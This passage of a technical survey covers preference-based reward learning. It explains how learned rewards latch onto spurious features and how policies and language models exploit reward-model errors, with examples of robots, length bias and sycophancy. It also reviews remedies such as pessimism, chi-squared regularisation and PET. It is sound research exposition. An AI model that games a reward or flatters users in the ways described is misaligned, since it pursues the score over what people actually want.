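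Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, attribute the problem to the assumption that people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards. They prove that comparisons made this way may fail to identify a reward with the right optimal policies when episodes can differ in length. The assumption also fits some human judgements badly. For example, if every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both total −2, so under this assumption people would be equally likely to prefer either segment.

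Their alternative is that people judge by regret, here meaning how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When each action has a certain outcome, the regret of a segment that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_k$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\big[R(\sigma)+V^*(s_k)\big]$$

If the goal is five steps away, the two steps towards it have a regret of $-5-(-2-3)=0$. The two steps away have a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$, and the model now predicts that people will choose the better segment 98% of the time. The constant also becomes identifiable, because it changes the optimal values. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, making it 1 instead of -1, delaying becomes the best behaviour, so the regrets change.

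Knox and colleagues collected human choices in a grid world and found that the regret model predicted those choices better and led to better policies. But their proof of identifiability holds only with infinitely many comparisons that cover every kind of segment, which a fixed dataset is not guaranteed to provide. The model also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour.

A simpler remedy is to record what happens after the task ends. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proposes adding transitions in which the finished state leads back to itself with a reward of zero. This gives the learned reward a fixed zero point and makes all episodes the same length. In the experiments, the added transitions moved the constant closer to its proper value, but not all the way.

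*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) removed variable-length episodes. Where a simulated robot's fall would have ended the episode, the researchers substituted a penalty that the agent had to learn. They did this because the end of an episode reveals information about the task even when the reward is hidden. The same kind of information allowed pessimistic algorithms to train hoppers on meaningless reward labels.

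### High test accuracy and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied how often a well-fitted reward depends on the wrong features. In their three main tasks, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They made 324 recordings of an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, then used the intended reward to choose the better recording in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. The reward was therefore learned from far more comparisons than people would normally provide, all of them correct.

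They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the intended reward, and scored each policy by both rewards. The figures are averages over three runs.

| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on unseen comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Learned reward of the policy trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward of the policy trained on the intended reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
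| Intended reward of the policy trained on the learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| Intended reward of the policy trained on the intended reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Success with the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success with the intended reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

In each task, the bad policy earned more learned reward than the good one. Policy training was therefore not the problem, because the RL algorithm had found behaviour that earned a high learned reward.

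In most of the feeding robot's recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between their positions fell as the spoon got closer. The learned reward used this difference instead of the distance. Both fall until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the signed difference keeps falling beyond it, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly more common in good recordings than in bad ones, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. The policy folded the arm and spun it very fast.

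More comparisons helped on only some tasks. As their number rose from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6% to 44% and then to 60%, but success at scratching never exceeded 2%. On halfcheetah, the larger datasets produced a reward roughly aligned with the intended one. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, where the intended reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input.

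They also varied the conditions to see what made the problem worse:

- **Distractor features.** The reaching robot's inputs include joint angles and velocities that play no part in the intended reward. Removing them improved the policy greatly, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removal did not help with feeding, because the signed difference comes from an input that the reward legitimately needs.
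- **Label noise.** Simulated users who sometimes chose the worse segment, or who skipped pairs in which both segments were bad, caused policy performance to plunge. The learned rewards still predicted test comparisons at least as well as those trained on perfect answers. One of these users gave the wrong answer in fewer than 3% of comparisons.
- **Hidden state.** When the reward network for feeding could not observe the food, intended reward fell from 126.1 to −120.8 and success from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the intended reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food either, so the missing information harmed the reward rather than the control of the arm.

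The hidden-state comparison starts from a much better learned reward than the main feeding experiment, where success was 60%. A larger reward network may explain the difference, since larger networks helped on this task with the largest dataset.

Noise could leave test accuracy intact because the test segments came from the same source as the training segments. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and intended rewards in the feeding task. On the states used for reward learning, the reward trained with noise was closer to the intended one than the reward trained without it (0.136 against 0.165), but on the states that the policies visited, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

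Two obvious fixes failed. The first was to collect new comparisons from the latest policy and update the reward, over 50 rounds. The rewards still predicted comparisons well, but the policies still performed badly. The second was to penalise behaviour that a separately trained network classified as unlike the recordings. This resembles pessimism, but the policy learned to exploit errors in both the reward and this network, and performance got worse.

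The policies in these experiments learned online in a simulator. An offline policy trained with effective pessimism would have had less opportunity to spin an arm faster than in any recording.

### When the reward follows the ripples

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a set of six tasks with misleading cues. In three of them, the agent crosses a grid to a goal while holding a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Agents in successful recordings stop at the goal, so calm water predicts success, even though the water settles wherever an agent stops. In the other three, the correct position or colour is the same in 90% of training environments but varies in the tests.

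The researchers limited poor recordings to 10% of the data, reasoning that people avoid serious failures in practice. This makes it harder to rule out still water as a cue for success, because failed attempts in which the agent stops in the wrong place show that the water can be still without the task having succeeded.

The reward was learned offline from the recordings, but the policy was trained online with PPO, a standard RL algorithm. The results therefore test the learned reward and do not show what an offline policy would have done with it. A pessimistic policy might still have failed in the water tasks if the data include an agent idling in the wrong place.

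Their remedy, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), replaces isolated comparisons with a ranking. It selects the recording whose rank would reveal most about the reward, places it in the ranking through a series of comparisons, and infers the remaining preferences. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, it infers that A beats C. A full ranking of 30 recordings with no ties yields 435 ordered pairs. IMPEC and the standard method were allowed the same number of questions. Each score in the table is an average return over five runs.

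| Task | Misleading cue | Standard method | IMPEC | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | Still water | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Still water | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Still water | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | Usual goal position | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | Usual key colour | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | Usual wall | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

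Chen and colleagues found that average performance depended mainly on how many of the five runs learned the spurious goal. Runs that learned this goal failed badly, which is why the standard method's returns on Lava had a standard deviation of 12.83, compared with 1.97 for IMPEC.

Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate well. The p-value of 0.08 on Lava means that a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Only Lava-Position has a p-value below the customary threshold of 0.05, and one such result among six tasks is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test. In a separate experiment with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method failed six times, again with a p-value of about 0.08. Choosing informative pairs without ranking them also failed six times, so the benefit, if it is real, probably comes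 partly from the ranking.

The standard method became about as consistent as IMPEC when it received ten times as many comparison pairs. The extra pairs could help because these datasets contain some recordings that separate the cue from the goal. Ranking makes better use of those recordings but cannot create them. If the recorded agent always stopped at the goal, still water and success would coincide at every rank.

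### Shortcuts in language-model reward models

Developers of language models use the same Bradley-Terry loss on a much larger scale. People, or other models, compare two responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Longer answers often win the comparisons because they contain more useful material, so length can become a shortcut, as height did for the hopper. Agreement with the user's opinion, known as sycophancy, can become another.

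Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, found that the scores of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model correlated strongly with response length and to a lesser degree with tone and sycophancy. Their method, PRISM, measures such features during training and penalises any correlation between them and the reward, which reduced the correlations almost to zero. PRISM was only slightly more accurate than the best competing method, scoring 87.8 against 87.0 on the benchmark RewardBench and 71.0 against 70.1 on RM-Bench. On RM-Bench's hardest items, it scored 46.9, below another model's 53.0.

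A reward model's bias can reverse from one subject to another. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that several reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer answers in mathematics. Correcting for a bias towards length in every subject would make this worse. The same paper describes a controlled test in which researchers add a sycophantic opening to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. If they add it independently, the response with the opening is the chosen one in 94% of pairs where only one response has it. A reward model can therefore predict the preferred response in most of those pairs from the opening alone.

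Benchmarks can contain shortcuts too. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a collection of human preferences for testing reward models, for superficial features that predict the preferred response. In the safety portion, apologetic refusals predicted it almost perfectly, with an odds ratio of 161. In another portion, length and formatting were the strongest predictors. The search found no significant predictors in the portion on following precise instructions, though it could have missed features its method cannot express. A reward model that relies on one of these shortcuts can do well on the benchmark for the same reason that Tien and colleagues' rewards did well on unseen comparisons.

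Many remedies require developers to name the shortcut in advance, as *DynaCF* (2026) points out. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by training a second network to reconstruct the prompt's intent from the response. A generic or flattering response contains little information about the prompt, so the network reconstructs the intent poorly, and the method uses the reconstruction error when it trains the reward model. In the paper's tests, the second network picked the shorter and less sycophantic response with 87.7% accuracy.

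Another approach changes the training data. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that training on ties, pairs of equally good responses, reduces reliance on spurious features. It selects the ties that should reduce this reliance most. In the hopper example, a tie can separate the effect of height from that of speed, which the other comparisons did not. If people call two equally fast segments a tie although one hopper is taller, the segments get the same total reward only if the weight on height is zero.

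Removing one shortcut may also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model with and without a penalty for length. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

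Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot show whether a correction to the reward fixed the problem or moved it elsewhere, even if the evaluators know the intended reward of every response in the set. None of the 30 published remedies they reviewed came with enough evidence to tell the difference. They recommend examining responses from policies optimised against the corrected reward, and tracking several features at once. Developers can easily generate such responses from a language model, but for a policy that chooses medical treatments, the same check would mean trying the treatments on patients.

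## What optimisation does with errors in a learned reward

Optimising a learned reward can produce a bad policy even when the reward contains no spurious feature. Random errors are enough, because optimisation favours behaviour that scores highly, and a score can be high because the behaviour is good or because the reward model overrates it.

Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good answers to a question, and a reward model scores them with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the developers keep only the answer with the highest score, that score will be too high by about 0.25 on average. With 1,000 answers, it will be too high by about 0.32. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) explains that this procedure, called best-of-N sampling, is a standard way to use a reward model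 without retraining the language model.

Selecting the highest-scoring answer still helps if the answers vary in quality as much as the errors vary in size. The highest-scoring of 100 answers is then about 0.18 better than average, though its score overstates its quality by about the same amount. Optimisation does serious harm when the errors are much larger for some answers than for others. Large errors are most likely for behaviour that is rare in the data, because the reward model had few examples of it to learn from.

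### Low average error and high regret

Hanneke and colleagues note that theorists often measure a reward model's quality by its average squared error on responses from the original language model. This average weights each response by its frequency, but a policy trained on the reward can choose a rare response every time.

For example, an agent makes a single choice among several actions with rewards between 0 and 1. The best action is worth 0.8. The learned reward is correct for every action except one, which makes up 0.1% of the data. That action is worth 0, but the learned reward gives it 1. The average error over the data is 0.001, yet the policy always chooses the overrated action and has a regret of 0.8. If the action were ten times rarer, the average error would fall to 0.0001 and the regret would stay the same.

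A short calculation shows when a small average error is enough. Let $\mu(a)$ be the frequency of action $a$ in the data and $\epsilon$ the average absolute error of the learned reward $\hat r$. Let $C(\pi)$ be the coverage ratio from Jiang and Xie, the largest value of $\pi(a)/\mu(a)$. Then the learned reward misjudges the return of any policy $\pi$ by at most $C(\pi)\,\epsilon$. The trained policy $\hat\pi$ earns at least as much learned reward as the truly best policy $\pi^*$, so

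$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\epsilon\,\big[C(\pi^*)+C(\hat\pi)\big]$$

In the example, $C(\hat\pi)=1/0.001=1{,}000$. Multiplying this by the average error gives 1, so the bound rules out nothing. If every action had a frequency of at least $m$, both ratios would be at most $1/m$ and the regret at most $2\epsilon/m$. A low error therefore guarantees a good policy only when it is small compared with the frequency of the rarest action. No fixed error threshold, such as 1%, is safe for every dataset, because a bad action can be rarer than the threshold. The same argument applies to sequences of decisions, with visit frequencies in place of action frequencies and an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

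More data of the same kind may not help either. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this with four actions described by two features. The intended reward gives the first feature a weight of −1 and the second a weight of 0.1. All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between actions 1 and 2. The other is between actions 2 and 3, and the person has a 27% chance of picking action 2, which is worse. The last column of the table shows the approximate Bradley-Terry fit when the person picks action 2 in that comparison and $n$ is large.

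| Action | Features | Intended reward | Learned reward after the misleading answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Only one answer gives information about the first feature's weight, so the fit sets that weight to the largest permitted value. The policy then chooses action 1 instead of action 4 and loses one point. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected regret is at least 0.1 however large $n$ becomes.

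Meanwhile, the reward model predicts the right probabilities for almost every comparison, since almost all of them concern the second feature. Zhu and colleagues measure the error in the weights by how much it affects the kinds of comparison in the data. By that measure, the misleading answer contributes an error of about 0.075 with 1,000 comparisons and 0.002 with a million, so the estimate converges even though the policy doesn't improve.

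### Uncertain actions and uncertain rewards

Pessimism can address this problem if it applies to the reward as well as to the policy's actions. Suppose that people have given option A 10,000 ratings with an average of 0.70, and option B four ratings with an average of 0.90. An algorithm that subtracts $1/\sqrt n$ from each average, where $n$ is the number of ratings, computes

$$A:\;0.70-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{10{,}000}}=0.69,\qquad B:\;0.90-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt4}=0.40$$

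It chooses A. If B's average stayed at 0.90, B would need 23 ratings to overtake A.

The result depends on what $n$ counts. Suppose the dataset contains 10,000 recordings of each option, but people rated only four recordings of B, and a reward model filled in 0.90 for the rest. An offline RL algorithm given these labels has 10,000 labelled examples of each option.

| Option | Recordings | Human ratings | Average | Score if $n$ counts recordings | Score if $n$ counts ratings |
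| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| B | 10,000 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.40 |

Pessimism about actions, which produces the survival instinct, depends only on the number of recordings. To be pessimistic about the reward, an algorithm needs an estimate of how much evidence supports each label.

The drawback of this protection is that choosing A loses 0.20 if B really is worth 0.90. The protection also covers only the uncertainty that comes from having few ratings, so it would not correct a mistake that all 10,000 people shared.

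### A pessimistic estimate from comparisons

With comparisons, there is no simple count of ratings for each action, because every answer concerns a difference between two actions. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure the evidence in terms of features. They assume that the intended reward is a weighted sum $\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$ of known features $\phi$, with unknown weights $\theta$. If $x_i$ is the difference between the features of the two actions in comparison $i$, the matrix

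$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top$$

records which feature differences people have judged, and how often.

Their method first fits the weights in the usual way, which gives an estimate $\hat\theta$. It then considers every set of weights within a distance $f$ of $\hat\theta$, where $\Sigma$ determines how distance is measured. For weights that the comparisons have tested often, this permits little variation, and for those they have barely tested, it permits a lot. The method scores each policy by the least favourable weights in this set and chooses the policy with the highest score. If $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the actions that $\pi$ takes, the score is

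$$\hat J(\pi)=(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top\hat\theta\;-\;f\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\big\|$$

The first term is the ordinary estimate. The second is the penalty for uncertainty, which corresponds to $1/\sqrt n$ in the example with two options. The full method adds a small constant to $\Sigma$ so that it is always invertible.

The method measures each policy relative to a reference vector $v$, because comparisons give information only about differences in reward. Suppose the only two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first feature, which they share, so with $v=(0,0)$ the penalty could be arbitrarily large. With $v=(1,0)$, the shared feature cancels and the penalty becomes small. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data.

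In the four-action example, we can use action 3, whose features are both zero, as the reference. The penalty for action 4 is then about $f$, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, while the penalty for action 1 is about $f\sqrt n$, which does not shrink. If the intended weights lie within the set, action 1 cannot score above its true reward of −0.9, so the method rejects it. The method chooses action 4 once there are enough comparisons to distinguish a reward of 0.1 from zero. Until then it may choose action 3, whose true reward is only 0.1 lower.

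This happens even though action 4 never appears in a comparison and action 1 appears in almost all of them. The comparisons established the value of the second feature, the only feature action 4 has, but left the value of the first feature almost unknown. A method that counted appearances would therefore be wrong to rate action 1's reward as the most certain.

The general guarantee is that, with high probability,

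$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2f\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v)\big\|$$

The coverage condition requires this last factor not to be too large. The comparisons need to cover only the features that distinguish the best policy from the reference point. In terms of the earlier bound, pessimism removes the need for the data to cover $\hat\pi$. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the guarantee by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage.

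The guarantee relies on knowing the right features and on people choosing as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The distance $f$ also grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. When one action is far better than another, people almost always choose the better one, so little can be learned from their choices about how much better it is.

For neural-network rewards, Zhu and colleagues can bound the error only by adding a term that does not vanish as the data grow. They suggest approximating the method with CQL, IQL or ATAC, or with a penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point. But running CQL on the output of a single reward model would not be enough, because CQL would treat the predicted labels as if they had been observed.

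### Optimising a language model against a fixed reward

Language-model developers generally use the second approach. They start with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually one already trained to imitate good responses, and train it against a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The prompt is the state, and the whole response is a single action.

The language model writes new responses during this training, but no person judges them. All information about the intended reward comes from the original comparisons, so the problem is offline in this respect.

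Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that maximising the learned reward alone can lead the model to exploit the reward's weaknesses. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for departing from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical. The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential of its reward:

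$$\pi(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Developers usually approximate this policy with PPO, which generates responses, scores them and adjusts the model in small steps.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

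$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ term cancels. DPO puts the remaining expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the recorded comparisons:

$$-\sum\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)$$

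where $y_w$ is the response people chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training needs no new responses, so DPO is fully offline.

The policy now contains the learned reward, along with its errors. The loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses, so it stays the same if training halves both. The freed probability goes to other responses, possibly ones nobody has compared.

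Both methods can over-optimise. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in which the intended reward rose and then fell as optimisation of a learned reward continued. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) cites later reports of the same decline with DPO, including one by Rafailov and colleagues (2024). The paper distinguishes this decline from ordinary overfitting because it arises from responses whose quality could not be determined from the comparisons. Collecting new judgements during training reduces the problem, which supports this explanation.

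Huang and colleagues ask whether the comparisons contain too little information or existing algorithms use that information badly. Only the second problem can be fixed without new data. They argue that the algorithms are at least part of the problem, since offline RL theory shows that pessimism can achieve good results from data with poor coverage.

### Why the KL penalty can be too weak

The KL penalty resembles pessimism, but it grows slowly as a rare response becomes more likely. For example, a reward model might give a reward of 1 to a response whose intended reward is 0 and whose reference probability is 0.01%, while correctly giving every other response 0. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy that maximises the learned reward minus the KL penalty multiplies the odds of the overrated response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to 69%.

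The KL divergence for this change is only about 5.7, because it depends on the logarithm of the almost 7,000-fold increase. The penalty is therefore 0.57, less than the 0.69 in learned reward that the policy gains.

Huang and colleagues propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. Apart from a constant, this is half the average of the probability ratio itself, without the logarithm:

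$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac12\Big(\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]-1\Big)$$

For the same change, the chi-squared penalty would be about 237. Under Huang and colleagues' combined penalty, the best policy only raises the probability of the overrated response to about 0.09%. In general, if rewards range from 0 to $R$, a response can become up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely under the KL penalty, but at most about $1+R/\beta$ times as likely under the combined penalty.

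The chi-squared divergence also has a direct connection to reward error. Write $\bar C(\pi)$ for the average ratio in the formula above. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big|\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r-r]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\bar C(\pi)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big]}$$

The left side is the reward model's error on the policy, and the last factor is its error on ordinary responses, which developers can estimate. The chi-squared divergence therefore limits how much the error can grow when the policy changes. In the example, the average squared error is 0.0001 and $\bar C$ is about 4,730 for the KL policy. The bound is 0.69, which is exactly how much the learned reward overestimates that policy's value.

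The resulting algorithm, χPO, differs from DPO mainly in replacing $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z$ is the probability ratio. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs depends on how well the reference model covers the policy the developers hope to match, whereas the number DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. They also show that adding an imitation term to the DPO loss, a popular remedy, does not provide χPO's stronger guarantee unless the set of possible policies satisfies a condition that language models do not meet.

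χPO's guarantee assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the model being trained can represent the best policy for the new objective. It also requires a good choice of $\beta$, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to make the best choice from the data. Setting $\beta$ without that knowledge still gives a guarantee, but a weaker one.

This analysis assumes that rewards have a known limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors that can be arbitrarily large. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are exceedingly rare, weakening the KL penalty can lead to arbitrarily high intended reward. If they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are less rare, some policies earn arbitrarily high learned reward but no more intended reward than the original model.

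A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy that devotes some of its probability to the most overrated responses gains learned reward at very little KL cost:

| Minimum error of the chosen responses | Probability given to them | Learned reward gained | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1% | at least 100 | 0.22 |
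| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | at least 1,000 | 0.03 |

The learned reward grows while the divergence falls, so no fixed $\beta$ can prevent exploitation. If the chance of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the first row would require a divergence of about 100, so the penalty could match the gain.

Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that errors in later reward sources may be heavy-tailed, since such distributions are common in practice. Developers could also cap the learned reward, which would bound the error if the intended reward is bounded too. A cap would not solve the problem in Huang and colleagues' analysis, which an error of 1 was enough to cause.

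### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, apply pessimism to the reward model itself. Their method, PET, begins with an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps. It uses best-of-64 sampling to find the responses that the current reward model rates most highly, lowers their scores relative to those of ordinary responses, and checks that the reward still explains the human comparisons. Formally, it minimises

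$$\big[V_r(\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(r))-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+w\,\mathcal L(r)$$

where $V_r$ is the average reward under $r$, $\mathcal L$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $w$ sets how much the comparisons count. If a response scores highly because the comparisons support it, lowering its score makes the loss worse. If the score was only a guess, lowering it costs nothing.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on TL;DR, a collection of online posts with summaries written by people. They used Pythia-1B, a small language model, for both the policies and the reward models, and a larger model to judge whether each generated summary was better than the human one. The table shows how often the generated summary won after PPO training and how far each policy had moved from the reference model.

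| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward left the policy far below the reference model's 25.6%. Training on the pessimistic reward gave good results without the penalty and worse ones with it, perhaps because combining the two was too conservative.

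PET also improved best-of-N sampling at every N that Xu and colleagues tried. It raised the win rate from 28.4% to 38.2% with 16 samples, and from 34.2% to 36.8% with 128 samples.

The main result is that a policy can move very far from the reference model without over-optimising, but Xu and colleagues' theory does not explain this. Their guarantee applies to best-of-N policies, and best-of-64 sampling can make a response at most 64 times as likely as it is under the reference model. The PPO policy has a KL divergence of 114 from that model, so its typical summaries are around $e^{114}$ times as likely. Only the experiment provides evidence that the pessimistic reward is trustworthy for the PPO policy.

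The practical advantage is also small on this task. PET's best win rate was 40.8%, against 40.2% for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, and a single language model judged the results. PET did better in a second test, where the model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. It scored 98.3, against 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. Another language model supplied both the comparisons and the final scores in this test, so the intended reward was known exactly.

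The same tests offer only weak support for chi-squared regularisation. χPO won 39.2% of the summary comparisons and DPO 38.8%, but on film reviews χPO scored 92.8, below DPO. Xu and colleagues wrote their own version of χPO because the original code was unavailable, so the comparison may understate how well χPO performs.

### When caution is not enough

Pessimism about a reward also requires that a reward exists. If most people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent their choices. Developers can then aim for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that coverage of a single good policy is not enough in this setting. This makes sense because a policy's quality depends on how it compares with every alternative, including those missing from the data. They obtain a guarantee for an iterative version of χPO, but it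 requires broader coverage.

Another objection is that caution during offline training could make later reward hacking worse. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train three versions of Qwen3-14B, a language model, with $\beta$ set to 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. A higher $\beta$ should keep the policy closer to the reference model. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward. Those models had learned from general preference data, while the intended reward was the share of correct answers.

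Sahoo and colleagues measured hacking by the gap between the learned and intended rewards, after dividing each by the size of its starting value. The positive gaps over the run added up to 31.1 for the lowest $\beta$, 43.0 for the middle and 145.8 for the highest. They conclude that more conservative offline training leads to more reward hacking, and report the ordering as statistically significant.

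Three settings of $\beta$ are too few to support that claim. Three values can be ranked in only six orders, so a perfect increase has a one-in-six chance of occurring even if $\beta$ makes no difference. Sahoo and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs, although their appendix recommends at least three random seeds. They also derive an optimal $\beta$ of 1.082 by fitting a curve with three adjustable parameters to the three points, which they acknowledge it fits exactly by construction.

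Measuring hacking by dividing a reward model's score by its starting value is also unreliable, because comparisons do not determine the zero point of the scores. If a score rises from 0.1 to 1.1, the ratio is 11. If every score were 10 points higher, the same rise would give a ratio of about 1.1.

The gaps were mostly negative, so the intended reward had grown more than the learned one relative to its starting value. Sahoo and colleagues interpret this backwards, as the learned reward overestimating performance. For the lowest $\beta$, the gap fell to about −3 million at one point, probably because the first batch had no correct answers. The calculation adds a constant of about $1.2\times10^{-7}$ to avoid dividing by zero, and a later accuracy of 36% divided by that constant is about 3 million. If that is the cause, the extreme value reflects an improvement in the model's answers. This run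 would also show a positive gap only when the model got every problem wrong, which could explain why its total was the smallest.

The proposed mechanism does not fit the measurements either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high $\beta$ reduces the policy's entropy (the variety of its word choices) and pushes its responses away from the data the reward models were trained on. But the entropies after DPO were almost identical, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative policy's entropy rose slightly during the later training. Its responses were also closer to the reward models' training data than those of the other policies. The proof in their appendix shows that entropy rises with $\beta$, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to establish. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09, which is consistent with their account.

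The three runs differed in both stages of training because the penalty in the later stage was also proportional to $\beta$, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two stages. Conservative offline training might still make some policies easier to exploit, but testing this would require the same later penalty in every run, several seeds for each setting and a direct report of how many problems the models solved.

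## Learning when rewards are missing, biased or corrupted

Pessimism limits the damage a wrong reward can do, but it does not correct the reward. Suppose two engineers have identical hopper datasets, with reward labels that favour forward movement. One wants the robot to move forwards and the other backwards. An algorithm that receives only these data will train the same policy for both, so it must fail at least one of them. Any method that repairs a reward therefore needs information from somewhere else, such as a few trustworthy labels or a recording of an expert.

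### Filling in missing labels with zeros

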